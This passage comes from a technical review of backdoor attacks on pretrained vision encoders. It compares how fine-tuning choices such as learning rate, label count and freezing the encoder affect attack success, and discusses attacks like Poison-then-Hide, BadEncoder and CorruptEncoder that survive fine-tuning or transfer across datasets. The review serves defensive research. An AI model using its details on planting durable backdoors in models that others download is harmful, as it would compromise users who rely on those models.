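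Kumar and colleagues checked this with a ResNet-50 on Living-17, a dataset of 17 animal categories. The classifier learned "bear", for example, from black bears and sloth bears, and they then tested it on brown bears and polar bears. They measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's features:

| Average distance moved | Images like the training data | Images of other subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning from a random head | 0.0188 | 0.0167 |
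| Head trained first, then full fine-tuning | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

Training the head first made the movement roughly 17 to 19 times smaller. The top row also shows how far a deep network departs from the linear theory, since images unlike the training data still moved about 89 percent as far as the others. Triggered images differ from the user's training data in a different way than polar bears do, so the same ratio may not apply to them, but there is little reason to expect their features to stay fixed while everything else moves.

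This suggests that full fine-tuning from a random head should disturb the link between the trigger and the target class more than fine-tuning from a trained head. With a trained head, the classifier starts out as a linear probe, so any backdoor that shows up under linear probing is already active, and the encoder then barely changes. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and changing the encoder more doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed, because the representations of triggered images and Rottweilers may move together and stay close to each other.

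Training the head before full fine-tuning raised average accuracy across the datasets tested from 85.1 to 85.7 percent on images like the training data, and from 59.3 to 68.9 percent on images from elsewhere. If the prediction is right, a user who trains this way gets a more accurate classifier but may also preserve more of whatever an attacker put into the encoder.

### Learning rate

The learning rate has the clearest measured effect on removal. Sha and colleagues varied it while fine-tuning supervised classifiers on clean data. At 0.0001, the attack success rate was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001, the backdoor faded gradually over 100 epochs, and at 0.1 it disappeared within one epoch. The largest rate also reduced clean accuracy.

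They therefore designed super-fine-tuning, a schedule that alternates between large and small learning rates. The rate repeatedly climbs from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back. After a number of epochs (ten worked well), the peak drops to 0.001. The large rates are meant to remove the backdoor, and the small ones to restore accuracy.

The difference is greatest for Blended, the attack that uses a faint picture as its trigger. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 97.8 percent after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to about 8 percent, roughly how often a classifier with no backdoor would choose the target class out of ten, while clean accuracy stayed near 94 percent. Both procedures retrained every weight on clean images, so knowing that a model was fully fine-tuned isn't enough to predict whether the backdoor survives.

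Super-fine-tuning doesn't always remove a backdoor. When Sha and colleagues used only a tenth of the clean data, the Blended attack kept an ASR of 95.4 percent on CIFAR-10. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 removed this backdoor too, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.9 to 88.1 percent.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found much the same with their repeatedly updated classifiers. When they raised a constant learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, no backdoor survived even one update, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92 to 60 percent. With a schedule that rises once to 0.5 and falls back to zero during each update, a single update removed the backdoor in most cases, and accuracy after all 15 updates was still 91 percent. Training for 20 epochs per update instead of five had only a limited effect. Increasing the step size was more effective than adding more small steps, as the curvature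 term would suggest.

All of these experiments used supervised classifiers. The only encoder attack that Sha and colleagues tested, BadEncoder, collapsed under ordinary fine-tuning, so they didn't need to try the special schedule on it. The BadEncoder experiment's learning rate of 0.0003 can't be compared directly with the supervised experiments' 0.1, because it used Adam and they used plain gradient descent.

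Users of a pretrained encoder also have a reason to avoid very large steps, which can destroy the features that made the encoder worth downloading. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, tried six learning rates on most datasets and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. That procedure is sensible, but it doesn't account for the trigger, so two rates with equal accuracy could leave very different backdoors.

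A low ASR after fine-tuning doesn't mean that every trace of the backdoor is gone, either. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned a BadNets classifier until its ASR fell from 95.4 to 7.3 percent, then let an attacker poison it again. The attacker needed two epochs to bring the ASR back to 93.5 percent, compared with seven to reach a similar ASR on a classifier that had never had a backdoor.

### Two backdoors in a traffic-sign classifier

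How the attacker planted the backdoor can matter even when the user's training is identical. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared attacks on a classifier for German traffic signs that a user then fine-tunes on Belgian ones. They chose ten classes that matched across the two countries. The German training set had 19,829 images and the Belgian dataset had 3,158. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard in a corner of the image.

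One attacker used BadNets to plant a backdoor by poisoning the German training images. Another planted a "handcrafted" backdoor by directly editing a trained network's weights. Fine-tuning on Belgian signs removed the handcrafted backdoor after one epoch, while the BadNets backdoor faded slowly.

The handcrafted backdoor is less durable, probably because it depends on a few precisely chosen weights that small changes can disrupt. A backdoor learned from data may involve many weights, as Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also suggested. Editing weights gives an attacker more control than poisoning data, but it doesn't produce a more durable backdoor unless the attacker uses that control for that purpose.

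The comparison is limited evidence about encoders because the networks were supervised and the attacks aimed only to cause mistakes. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on triggered images rather than how many the networks assigned to a chosen class. The closely matched classes may also have helped the BadNets backdoor survive.

Their own attack changes the network's architecture instead of its weights, adding a path that detects the trigger and disrupts the later layers. Because the path contains no trainable weights, no amount of fine-tuning would reliably remove the backdoor. It survived even when the user discarded all the attacker's weights and trained from scratch on photographs of faces. But the attack can't make the network assign images to a class the attacker chooses, and a user could find it by inspecting the architecture.

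### Attacks designed to survive full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning doesn't always remove backdoors in the weights either. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that suppresses a backdoor before release so that the user's full fine-tuning will revive it. The attacker can't alter the user's data or training, but must anticipate the user's kind of task and which class to target, and collect a small labeled dataset that resembles the user's.

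Jin and colleagues tested the attack on ResNets, on CLIP and on DINOv2, a large self-supervised vision encoder. In one test, the user trained a classifier for RESISC, a set of overhead images in 45 classes. With a ResNet-50, the attack success rate was 0.01 percent before fine-tuning and 87 percent afterwards. With CLIP, it rose from 6 to 60 percent. Testing such an encoder before fine-tuning would therefore understate the risk.

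The earlier attacks in the comparison are also designed to become active after fine-tuning, but they depend on stronger assumptions about it. Hibernated Backdoor and FAB are designed for cases where the user's task is similar to the original one. Latent Backdoor is designed for fine-tuning that leaves some layers frozen. In its original evaluation, its attack success rate fell from 99 percent to zero when the user tuned every layer.

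The most demanding comparison used new data for the final test. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue with or without a tumour, and the user trained on images from three hospitals and tested on a fourth. UC Merced is another set of overhead images; here the attacker prepared the backdoor with RESISC images, and "parking lot" was the target in both datasets. The flip rates after full fine-tuning were:

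| Attack | ResNet-50, Camelyon17 | ResNet-50, UC Merced | CLIP, UC Merced | DINOv2, Camelyon17 | DINOv2, UC Merced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 71.8% | 87.5% | 48.9% | 40.5% | 39.7% |
| Hibernated | 63.3% | 12.3% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| FAB | 58.3% | 17.9% | 0.3% | 23.2% | 5.3% |
| Latent | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

The new attack's lead is large on UC Merced but less certain on Camelyon17. With a ResNet-50 on Camelyon17, the margin of error is 12 points for the new attack's flip rate and 16 points for Hibernated's. On SVHN, the three strongest attacks were nearly tied, with ASRs between 52 and 54 percent.

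Flip rates are essential for Camelyon17 because it has only two classes and the attacker's target, "no tumour", is the correct answer for many of the images. A classifier that ignores the trigger can therefore still have a high ASR. With the ResNet-50, Latent Backdoor had an ASR of 57.0 percent but a flip rate of only 1.9 percent, so nearly all the images counted as successes were ones the classifier would have called "no tumour" anyway. Poison-then-Hide's flip rate was also lower than its ASR, at 71.8 percent compared with 91.9 percent, but most of its effect remains.

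More clean data didn't defeat the attack by itself. In one test on SVHN, the user had about 200 times as many images as the attacker, and the ASR after fine-tuning was still 55 percent. Further training didn't always help either. Pruning inactive parts of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 cut the ASR from 87 to 20 percent but also lowered clean accuracy from 93 to 62 percent. When the user fine-tuned again to recover accuracy, the ASR rose to 48 percent.

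Jin and colleagues found that the backdoor survived better when the attacker's encoder had also learned the legitimate task well, though the correlation was moderate (0.54). They suggest that the backdoor then relies on the same features as the task, so it is harder for clean training to erase the backdoor while improving performance on the task. Their mathematical results don't explain why fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor.

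The attack can also fail when the attacker guesses the task correctly but not the style of the images. When Jin and colleagues prepared it for SVHN and the user trained on SVHN, the flip rate was 45 percent. When the user trained on MNIST instead, it was 0.04 percent, even though both datasets contain the same ten digits and the classifier reached 99 percent accuracy.

Overlap between the user's data and the attacker's can also remove the backdoor. Another test added clean, correctly labeled copies of the images the attacker had poisoned to the user's training set. The flip rate was 99.6 percent with no copies, 6.4 percent with copies of three quarters of the images, and zero with copies of all of them. Results for partial overlap varied greatly from run to run. Clean examples can therefore erase a backdoor even if the classifier never sees the trigger during training. In the linear example,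 they could not do this through the trigger column, which was fixed.

CLIP-Inspector, a defence that works only on CLIP, did better than general defences. It identified all five backdoored CLIP models in the test and reduced the attack success rate to about 2 percent with little loss of accuracy.

These results show that retraining every weight on clean images does not always make a downloaded encoder safe. They provide much less evidence about data poisoning, where the attacker cannot train the encoder on labeled images like the user's or suppress the backdoor before release.

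## How does the number of labels change the outcome?

More clean labels tend to strengthen a backdoor when the encoder is frozen, because they make the head more accurate without changing the attacker's features. When the user fine-tunes every weight, more labels usually also mean more updates to the encoder, which can weaken the backdoor. Researchers have measured the first effect directly on poisoned encoders, but the evidence for the second comes from other kinds of models.

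### Ten times as many labels on a frozen encoder

Saha and colleagues trained linear heads on their poisoned encoders with 1 percent of the ImageNet-100 labels, about 13 images per class, and again with 10 percent, about 130 per class. These are the means over their ten pairs of target class and patch:

| Pretraining method | Labels | False positives (of 4,950) | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, patched images |
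|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 1% | 461 | 50.1% | 42.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 10% | 606 | 61.6% | 51.0% |
| BYOL | 1% | 1,442 | 61.6% | 38.9% |
| BYOL | 10% | 1,872 | 72.7% | 40.2% |
| MSF | 1% | 830 | 60.1% | 39.6% |
| MSF | 10% | 1,491 | 68.4% | 40.6% |

On unpoisoned encoders, the same patches caused only 13 to 23 false positives at either budget, so the increase comes from the poisoning. The extra labels also did little to improve accuracy on images with the trigger. On the poisoned BYOL encoder, they raised accuracy by 11 points on clean images but by only about one point on patched ones. On an unpoisoned BYOL encoder, they raised accuracy on patched images by 13 points.

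The changes behind these means varied widely. False positives rose in 23 of the 30 combinations of pretraining method and target class, and fell in seven. For MoCo v2, more than half of the total increase came from the Rottweiler class, where false positives rose from 458 to 1,310. Without that class, the mean rose only from 461 to 528. With BYOL and "ambulance" as the target, false positives fell from 916 to 429.

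With Rottweiler as the target, the MSF encoder produced 14 false positives at 1 percent of the labels, and the targeted attack seemed to have failed. At 10 percent, it produced 382. A low count with very few labels therefore doesn't show that an encoder is safe for someone who has more labels. However, Saha and colleagues report only one result for each encoder and budget, so some of these changes may be due to which 13 images per class they happened to use.

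The CTRL experiments varied the number of labeled images per class in smaller steps, from 10 to 50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three pretraining methods. As the number of labels increased, clean accuracy and ASR both rose and varied less from run to run. With SimSiam on CIFAR-10, the ASR had settled at around 75 percent by 50 labels per class.

### Why a more accurate head can be more vulnerable

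A simplified head makes the reason easier to see. Suppose the head compares a test image with the user's labeled images and picks the class with the highest average similarity. Let m be how much more similar a triggered cat is, on average, to Rottweilers than to cats. Let s be the standard deviation of its similarity to individual images within a class. With n labeled images per class, the chance that the head prefers "Rottweiler" to "cat" is roughly

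$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The earlier example with α = 0.6 had a margin m of 0.075. Taking s = 0.2 for illustration gives:

| Labeled images per class | Triggered cat slightly closer to Rottweilers (m = 0.075) | Triggered cat slightly closer to cats (m = −0.075) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 13 | 83% | 17% |
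| 130 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With more labels, the head's predictions for triggered images depend less on which images the user labeled and more on where pretraining has placed the triggered images. If they are closer to the target class than to any other, the ASR rises. If they are slightly closer to another class, the ASR falls, which may explain some of the seven decreases. In both cases the result becomes more stable, as it did for CTRL.

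With 100 classes, a poorly estimated head can also assign an image to any of dozens of unrelated classes by chance. More labels reduce these errors, which improves accuracy on clean images but also makes the attack more successful on triggered images whose features are already close to those of Rottweilers.

### More data when the whole network changes

Sha and colleagues varied the amount of clean data used for super-fine-tuning, their schedule of alternating large and small learning rates. A fifth of the data was enough to remove most of the backdoors they tested. On CIFAR-10, the Blended attack had an attack success rate of 95.4 percent after tuning on a tenth of the data and 4.4 percent after tuning on a fifth. On CIFAR-100, tuning on a tenth of the data left Blended's success rate at 98.8 percent, but tripling the peak learning rate reduced it to 0.4 percent.

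These were ordinary supervised classifiers, and the clean data came from the dataset the attacker had poisoned. Sha and colleagues didn't vary the amount of data in their encoder experiment.

A second test varies the amount of data more widely but differs even more from the Rottweiler attack. *Context is the Key* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2024) studies a vision transformer that takes an example of an image task, such as a rainy photograph beside a version without the rain, and applies the same task to a new picture. The attacker trains the model to produce a plain green image when the trigger is present. The user then fine-tunes the model for five epochs on 1, 10 or 100 percent of the clean data for the attacked task.

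Since the model produces images, there is no ASR. Abad and colleagues instead measured how much of the model's normal quality score the trigger destroys:

| Attacked task | Before tuning | 1% of data | 10% of data | 100% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a scene into objects | 89.8% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 73.5% |
| Brightening dark photographs | 36.3% | 36.3% | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| Removing rain | 52.4% | 54.1% | 51.8% | 16.5% |

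Tuning on 1 or 10 percent of the data had almost no effect on the backdoor. Tuning on the full dataset greatly weakened it for rain removal but left most of the damage on the other two tasks. Abad and colleagues write that tuning removed the backdoor from the simpler tasks, including brightening, but the brightening figures barely changed.

The kind of fine-tuning data also mattered. After an attack on rain removal, the trigger still cut the score by 43.5 percent when the model was fine-tuned on all the data for dividing scenes into objects, compared with 16.5 percent when it was fine-tuned on rain removal itself.

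Neither study tests contrastive data poisoning, so they don't show how many labels a user would need to remove a backdoor like the Rottweiler one. Wang and colleagues fully tuned encoders with that kind of backdoor, but they tested only one number of labels for each dataset. Comparing their two datasets doesn't show the effect of label count either, because ImageNet-100, where full tuning removed more of the backdoor, had fewer labels per class than CIFAR-10 (about 130 against 500) but more labels in total (about 13,000 against 5,000).

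More recent work mostly varies factors other than the number of labels. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated six poisoning attacks on contrastive encoders. Its summary of the attacks' weaknesses rates sensitivity to the downstream task, the dataset and the pretraining method, but not to the number of labels. In the SVHN test in *Poison-then-Hide* that gave the user about 200 times as much data as the attacker, only the attacker's share changed. The user always had the full dataset of roughly 600,000 images, so the test doesn't measure the effect of the number of labels.

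*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) varies the number of labels while testing a defence for semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labeled and many unlabeled images together. With 4 to 400 labels per class, it reports an ASR of at most 3.2 percent for one type of trigger across four datasets. The defence was active throughout, so the consistently low ASR is evidence that it works with few labels, but doesn't show how the number of labels would affect ASR without the defence.

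### Labels and updates

Most of these comparisons change two things at once. If a user keeps the batch size and the number of epochs fixed, ten times as many labeled images also means ten times as many updates to the weights. With batches of 100 images:

| Labeled images | Epochs | Updates | Times the network sees each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 20 |
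| 10,000 | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |

An experimenter could isolate the effect of labels by comparing training on 1,000 labeled images for 20 epochs with training on 10,000 for two epochs. Comparing 20 epochs with 200 on the same 1,000 images would isolate the effect of updates.

Saha and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed, at 40 for the MoCo v2 and MSF heads and 500 for the BYOL heads, so the heads trained on more labels also received about ten times as many updates. But undertrained heads probably don't explain the whole increase in false positives. With 1 percent of the labels, the BYOL head processed about 650,000 images over all epochs, more than the 520,000 that the MoCo v2 head processed with 10 percent. Even so, more labels raised BYOL's false positives by 30 percent.

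CTRL's CIFAR-10 curve better separates the effect of more labels from that of more training updates, perhaps by accident. With the default batch size of 512, every budget from 10 to 50 images per class fits into one batch, so the head always gets 20 updates in 20 epochs. If the experiment used those defaults, the rise in ASR came from the labels. On CIFAR-100, the same settings would have increased the updates from 40 to 200.

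For full fine-tuning, updates matter more because each one can move the encoder. A theorem in *Poison-then-Hide* limits how far plain gradient descent can take the weights from their starting point:

$$\lVert\theta_T-\hat{\theta}\rVert \le \frac{\gamma}{L}\left((1+\eta L)^T-1\right).$$

Here θ̂ is the released model, θ_T the model after T updates, η the learning rate, γ the size of the first gradient and L a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. When ηLT is small, the right-hand side is close to γηT. The number of labels doesn't appear in the bound, but at a fixed number of epochs, ten times as many labels means about ten times as many updates, which raises the bound about tenfold. A learning rate ten times as large has the same effect. The bound is only an upper limit, so the weights may not move far even after many updates.

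The Blended backdoor may have survived more because the weights moved too little than because there were too few labeled images. Sha and colleagues trained with batches of 256 images and recommend ten epochs with the high peak learning rate. If those settings stayed the same, that phase lasted about 1,950 updates on all of CIFAR-10, 390 on a fifth of it and 195 on a tenth. A larger learning rate removed the backdoor without any additional labels.

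The number of updates only partly explains the results in the transformer study. The full dataset for brightening photographs had only about 485 images, so over five epochs the model saw roughly 2,400 images, counting repeats. That is fewer than the 6,500 it saw with a tenth of the rain data, so it is unsurprising that the backdoor survived. But with the full dataset for dividing scenes into objects, the model saw about 100,000 images, more than with the full rain dataset, and most of that backdoor survived too.

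Repeating a small dataset many times isn't equivalent to collecting more images. Once a network classifies its labeled images confidently, its errors on them are close to zero, and further epochs change the weights very little. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of supervised backdoors, a model trained with 5 percent of its data poisoned was already 99 percent accurate on the small clean set reserved for fine-tuning. With 10 percent poisoned, it was 92 percent accurate, and according to the paper, this poorer fit allows fine-tuning to change the weights more. A downloaded encoder with a new head starts with larger errors, but they may shrink quickly when there are only a handful of images per class.

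Fine-tuning with many clean images and updates may not remove a backdoor if the attacker controls the weights. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes a tampered CLIP encoder that kept an average attack success rate (ASR) of 94 percent after three epochs of tuning on 30,000 clean photographs.

### The user with few labels

Someone with 13 labeled images per class has the most reason to freeze the encoder, because full fine-tuning takes more compute and would adjust about 11 million weights in a ResNet-18 using only 1,300 images. Freezing the encoder, however, loses any protection that retraining it might provide. If the user later collects ten times as many labels and retrains only the head, the patch attack's mean success rates across pretraining methods range from 12 to 38 percent, up from 9 to 29 percent.

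Full tuning can be a better choice than freezing even when labels are few. It made the CTRL classifiers more accurate, and the masked autoencoder needed it because a linear head performed poorly. Training can also be long with few labels. The masked autoencoder trained for 100 epochs on 1 percent of the labels, which is about 130,000 image presentations. That is not far below the 195,000 in Wang and colleagues' ImageNet-100 test, which used ten times as many labels.

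The number of labels may therefore matter most when having more of them leads a user to retrain every weight instead of only the head.

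## Does the backdoor carry over to a different downstream dataset?

A backdoor can cause errors on a downstream dataset even if that dataset lacks the attacker's target class. If the attacker tied a patch to Rottweilers, a flower classifier can't label a patched photograph "Rottweiler", because it has no such class. But a frozen encoder gives the photograph the same features whatever the user's task is, and the head has to assign those features to one of the user's classes. Nearly all patched images may then get the same wrong label, or the errors may be spread over many classes.

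The mixing model from the CTRL work gives a rough idea of when this happens. Suppose the original target class is "truck", the trigger's feature matches that of trucks, and the trigger has weight α in a triggered image's feature. Let ρ be the similarity between trucks and one of the user's classes, say "pickup truck". If cats are unrelated to both, a triggered cat has a similarity of about 1 − α to cats and αρ to pickup trucks. The head prefers "pickup truck" when

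$$\rho > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

A moderately strong backdoor (α = 0.6) should carry over only to classes that resemble the original target, because it requires a similarity above 0.67. A very strong one (α = 0.9) requires a similarity above only 0.11, so it could redirect images even when the user's classes have little to do with the target.

### Accuracy losses between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

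Li and colleagues tested CTRL by pretraining on one CIFAR dataset and training the classifier on the other. Both contain small photographs, but their classes differ. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on a SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 was 55.7 percent accurate on clean images and 20.5 percent accurate on triggered ones.

The errors tended to fall in classes that resemble the original target. When the target was "truck", the downstream classifier often predicted "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". This example must come from a test in the other direction, because "truck" is a CIFAR-10 class and the other three are CIFAR-100 classes. In the full-ImageNet experiment by Saha and colleagues, patched images were similarly classified as several dog breeds, even though "Rottweiler" was available. That experiment didn't change the dataset, but it suggests that patched images would be classified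 as other breeds if a user's task left Rottweilers out.

Li and colleagues repeated the transfer test with more pretraining methods in their later comparison of supervised and contrastive backdoors. The last column below converts their results into a rough estimate of the share of images that the trigger disrupts. The estimate assumes that the model classifies disrupted images with chance accuracy and the others with its normal accuracy.

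| Pretraining → downstream | Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, triggered | Estimated share disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | Supervised | 15.1% | 7.2% | 56% |
| | SimCLR | 30.1% | 3.9% | 90% |
| | BYOL | 32.1% | 8.7% | 75% |
| | MoCo | 28.3% | 4.7% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Supervised | 46.7% | 14.3% | 88% |
| | SimCLR | 53.3% | 18.1% | 81% |
| | BYOL | 60.7% | 16.4% | 87% |
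| | MoCo | 55.7% | 14.3% | 91% |

These results don't show that contrastive backdoors generally transfer better. When the downstream dataset is CIFAR-100, the supervised network loses only 7.9 points, much less than the contrastive encoders, but it had only 15.1 points to lose. In the other direction, the trigger disrupts the supervised network about as much as it disrupts the contrastive encoders.

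The SimCLR result from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 closely matches the original CTRL test, with a drop of 35.2 points in both. Mostly the same people ran both experiments with the same kind of trigger, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a downstream dataset "may not mitigate contrastive backdoor attacks". They probably kept the encoder frozen in this test, although they never say so outright, so the result is probably not evidence about full fine-tuning. They define fine-tuning as adapting an encoder "by fine-tuning a classifier", and say they pretrained the encoder on one dataset and fine-tuned the classifier on the other. In a separate experiment where they did train both parts, they name both the encoder and the classifier head.

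### What does a drop in accuracy show?

A drop in accuracy doesn't show which wrong labels the classifier gives. On a balanced ten-class test, a classifier that gives every triggered image the same label is 10 percent accurate, and so is one that guesses at random. The first classifier would be far more useful to an attacker, especially one who could find out the label in advance.

Li and colleagues observed that the downstream classifier assigned most triggered images to a single wrong class. They suspect that the triggered images stay clustered and lie near a downstream class that resembles the original target. An attacker might be able to predict that class when the user's task includes an obviously similar one, such as "pickup truck" for "truck". If the classes are less similar, the attacker would have to test the finished classifier to find out.

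Neither transfer test shows how much accuracy a clean encoder loses when the same trigger is present, so some of the drop could come from the trigger pattern itself. The supervised network can't serve as a clean baseline because it appears to have been backdoored too.

Two things suggest that the backdoor causes most of the drop. A pattern that merely made images harder to recognize would be less likely to send most of them to one class. And in the test by Chen and colleagues where CTRL failed on ImageNet-100, the pattern didn't lower accuracy at all. But their encoder had learned to handle blur, unlike the original CTRL encoders, which may therefore be more sensitive to faint patterns even without poisoning.

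### When the attacker knows the user's task

An attacker can avoid the missing-class problem by picking a class from the downstream task and adding pictures of it to the pretraining data. CorruptEncoder, the cut-out attack by Zhang and colleagues, works this way. The attacker must choose the downstream task and target class before pretraining and find a few photographs of that class, but doesn't need to know the pretraining settings.

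Zhang and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 encoders with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes. They then trained linear heads to classify the same 100 classes, 100 other ImageNet classes, cat and dog breeds (Pets), and flower species (Flowers). They also tested PoisonedEncoder, an earlier attack that combines two kinds of pictures in one poisoned image.

| ASR by attack | Same ImageNet classes | Other ImageNet classes | Pets | Flowers |
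|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Patched photographs | 5.5% | 14.3% | 4.6% | 1% |
| CTRL | 28.8% | 20.5% | 35.4% | 18% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 76.7% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 44.4% |
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 89% |

These attacks are targeted and have clean-encoder baselines, so they are much stronger evidence of transfer than the CIFAR accuracy losses. They also show that a user's task can be open to a targeted attack even when it contains a class that was absent from the ordinary pretraining images. On the other ImageNet classes, CorruptEncoder reached attack success rates between 84 and 99 percent with four targets: hunting dog, ski mask, Rottweiler and Komondor, a breed of sheepdog.

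CorruptEncoder works only if the head classifies the attacker's example photographs correctly. This may be why Pets, the task with the lowest clean accuracy (57 percent on the backdoored encoder), also has the lowest attack success rate. The tasks also have different target classes, so accuracy may not fully explain the result.

The experiment somewhat favored the attackers. Zhang and colleagues took CorruptEncoder's three example photographs per class from the downstream dataset's test set, whereas a real attacker might have to use web photographs that look less like the user's. The patch attack and CTRL had an even larger advantage because they used 650 images from the downstream dataset. CorruptEncoder's results also may not generalize, since its improved version reached only 20 to 55 percent in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, which used a single dataset for both stages.

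*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* argues that CTRL and BLTO need the pretraining and downstream datasets to have matching distributions. The table above doesn't support this for CTRL when the attacker poisons with images from the user's target class. CTRL did better on Pets than on the original ImageNet classes, although it was fairly weak on both. It seems to matter more whether the poisoned photographs show a class in the user's dataset.

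The patch attack even worked better on the other ImageNet classes than on the same ones. A likely reason is that almost all pretraining images of the target class had the patch when the task changed, whereas the pretraining data also included clean photographs of that class when the task stayed the same. Saha and colleagues likewise found a much stronger effect when they patched every image of a class instead of half. But the two tasks had different target classes, which could also explain the difference.

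An attacker who can't predict which downstream task a user will choose can target several at once. Zhang and colleagues attacked three, with a separate target class for each, and found that the attacks still worked.

### Attackers who control the weights

Weight-tampering attacks transfer more reliably, at least when the user freezes the encoder. In BadEncoder, the attacker takes the reference photograph from a class in the user's task, even if the original pretraining data don't include that class.

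Two later attacks keep BadEncoder's basic design. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* introduces DRUPE, which spreads triggered images across the target class's region of feature space to make them harder for defenders to spot. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* introduces INACTIVE, which uses a trained generator to produce a faint trigger. The results below are for classifiers on top of ResNet-18 encoders. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and SVHN contains images of house-number digits.

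| Pretraining → downstream | Clean-encoder baseline for BadEncoder | BadEncoder | DRUPE | INACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 10.4% | 99.7% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 → GTSRB | 2.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| STL-10 → GTSRB | 1.7% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 37.5% | 99.1% | 96.2% | 98.8% |
| STL-10 → SVHN | 46.1% | 97.6% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

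The success rate hardly drops when the downstream dataset contains traffic signs or digits, which have nothing in common with the animals and vehicles in the pretraining data. Jia and colleagues also attacked larger encoders, including one that Google had pretrained on ImageNet. With the backdoor, the success rate on traffic signs for that encoder was 98.9 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for the clean version.

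The attacker doesn't need the original pretraining images either. When Jia and colleagues used photographs of food to plant the backdoor in an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 98 percent of the time on STL-10, 93 percent on GTSRB and 85 percent on SVHN.

INACTIVE's figures need more caution than BadEncoder's. INACTIVE trains its trigger generator partly to make triggered images resemble the target class in feature space. BLTO does much the same, and its triggers often worked on clean encoders. INACTIVE's main comparison reports the accuracy of clean encoders but not their ASR with its trigger, so it is unclear how much of the ASR comes from the backdoor.

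Some triggers transfer poorly even when the attacker controls the weights. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* also reports a test that used BadEncoder's method to plant CTRL's frequency pattern. When the downstream task was classifying traffic signs, the ASR was 98 percent for the CIFAR-10 encoder but only 8 percent for the STL-10 encoder. Across all six pairs of encoder and downstream dataset, it ranged from 3 to 98 percent. Because the attacker edited the encoder directly, the test doesn't measure how well CTRL transfers as a data-poisoning attack, although the paper treats it as evidence that CTRL transfers poorly.

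### Why did BadEncoder fail on CIFAR-10?

Sha and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.2 percent for BadEncoder from STL-10 to CIFAR-10 with the encoder frozen. But Jia and colleagues had reported 98.5 percent for this pair, and Tao and colleagues measured 98.8 percent when they repeated the attack for comparison.

The reference photograph may explain the gap. When Jia and colleagues attacked an STL-10 classifier with three different photographs of trucks, the results were:

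| Reference photograph | ASR |
|---|---|
| Truck 0 | 99.7% |
| Truck 1 | 11.6% |
| Truck 2 | 0.2% |
| All three together | 99.2% |

The finished classifier recognized the first truck but misclassified the other two, and Jia and colleagues attribute the low rates to these errors. Tao and colleagues found that BadEncoder's triggered images had almost identical features, with an average similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for clean images. When features are this similar, a small change in the head's decision boundary can change the predicted class of nearly all the triggered images at once.

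A misclassified reference photograph would therefore produce a rate like the one Sha and colleagues found. They didn't test this explanation, and say only that BadEncoder is "not stable in all datasets". Counting the wrong class as the target would produce the same rate. Listing the labels the classifier gave to triggered images would show whether they all went to one wrong class.

The high published success rates depend partly on a favorable choice of photograph. In their default setup, Jia and colleagues assume that the backdoored classifier classifies the reference photograph correctly. Tao and colleagues reused the same reference photographs, so their success on this pair of datasets doesn't show that BadEncoder works with an arbitrary photograph. A real attacker can't check the user's finished classifier in advance but can use several photographs. In the truck experiment, one correctly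 classified photograph was enough.

### Three kinds of dataset change

How easily a backdoor transfers should depend on how the datasets differ. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, so moving between them mostly means new images of the same kinds of object. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have different but often related classes. Traffic signs have no counterpart in either CIFAR dataset.

The table sorts the results by these differences. It leaves out the tests that planted CTRL's pattern by editing the weights.

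| Change of dataset | Data poisoning, frozen encoder | Weight tampering, frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same classes, new images (CIFAR-10 and STL-10) | No result | 97–99.7%, but 0.2–12% in three tests | BadEncoder: 12.7% |
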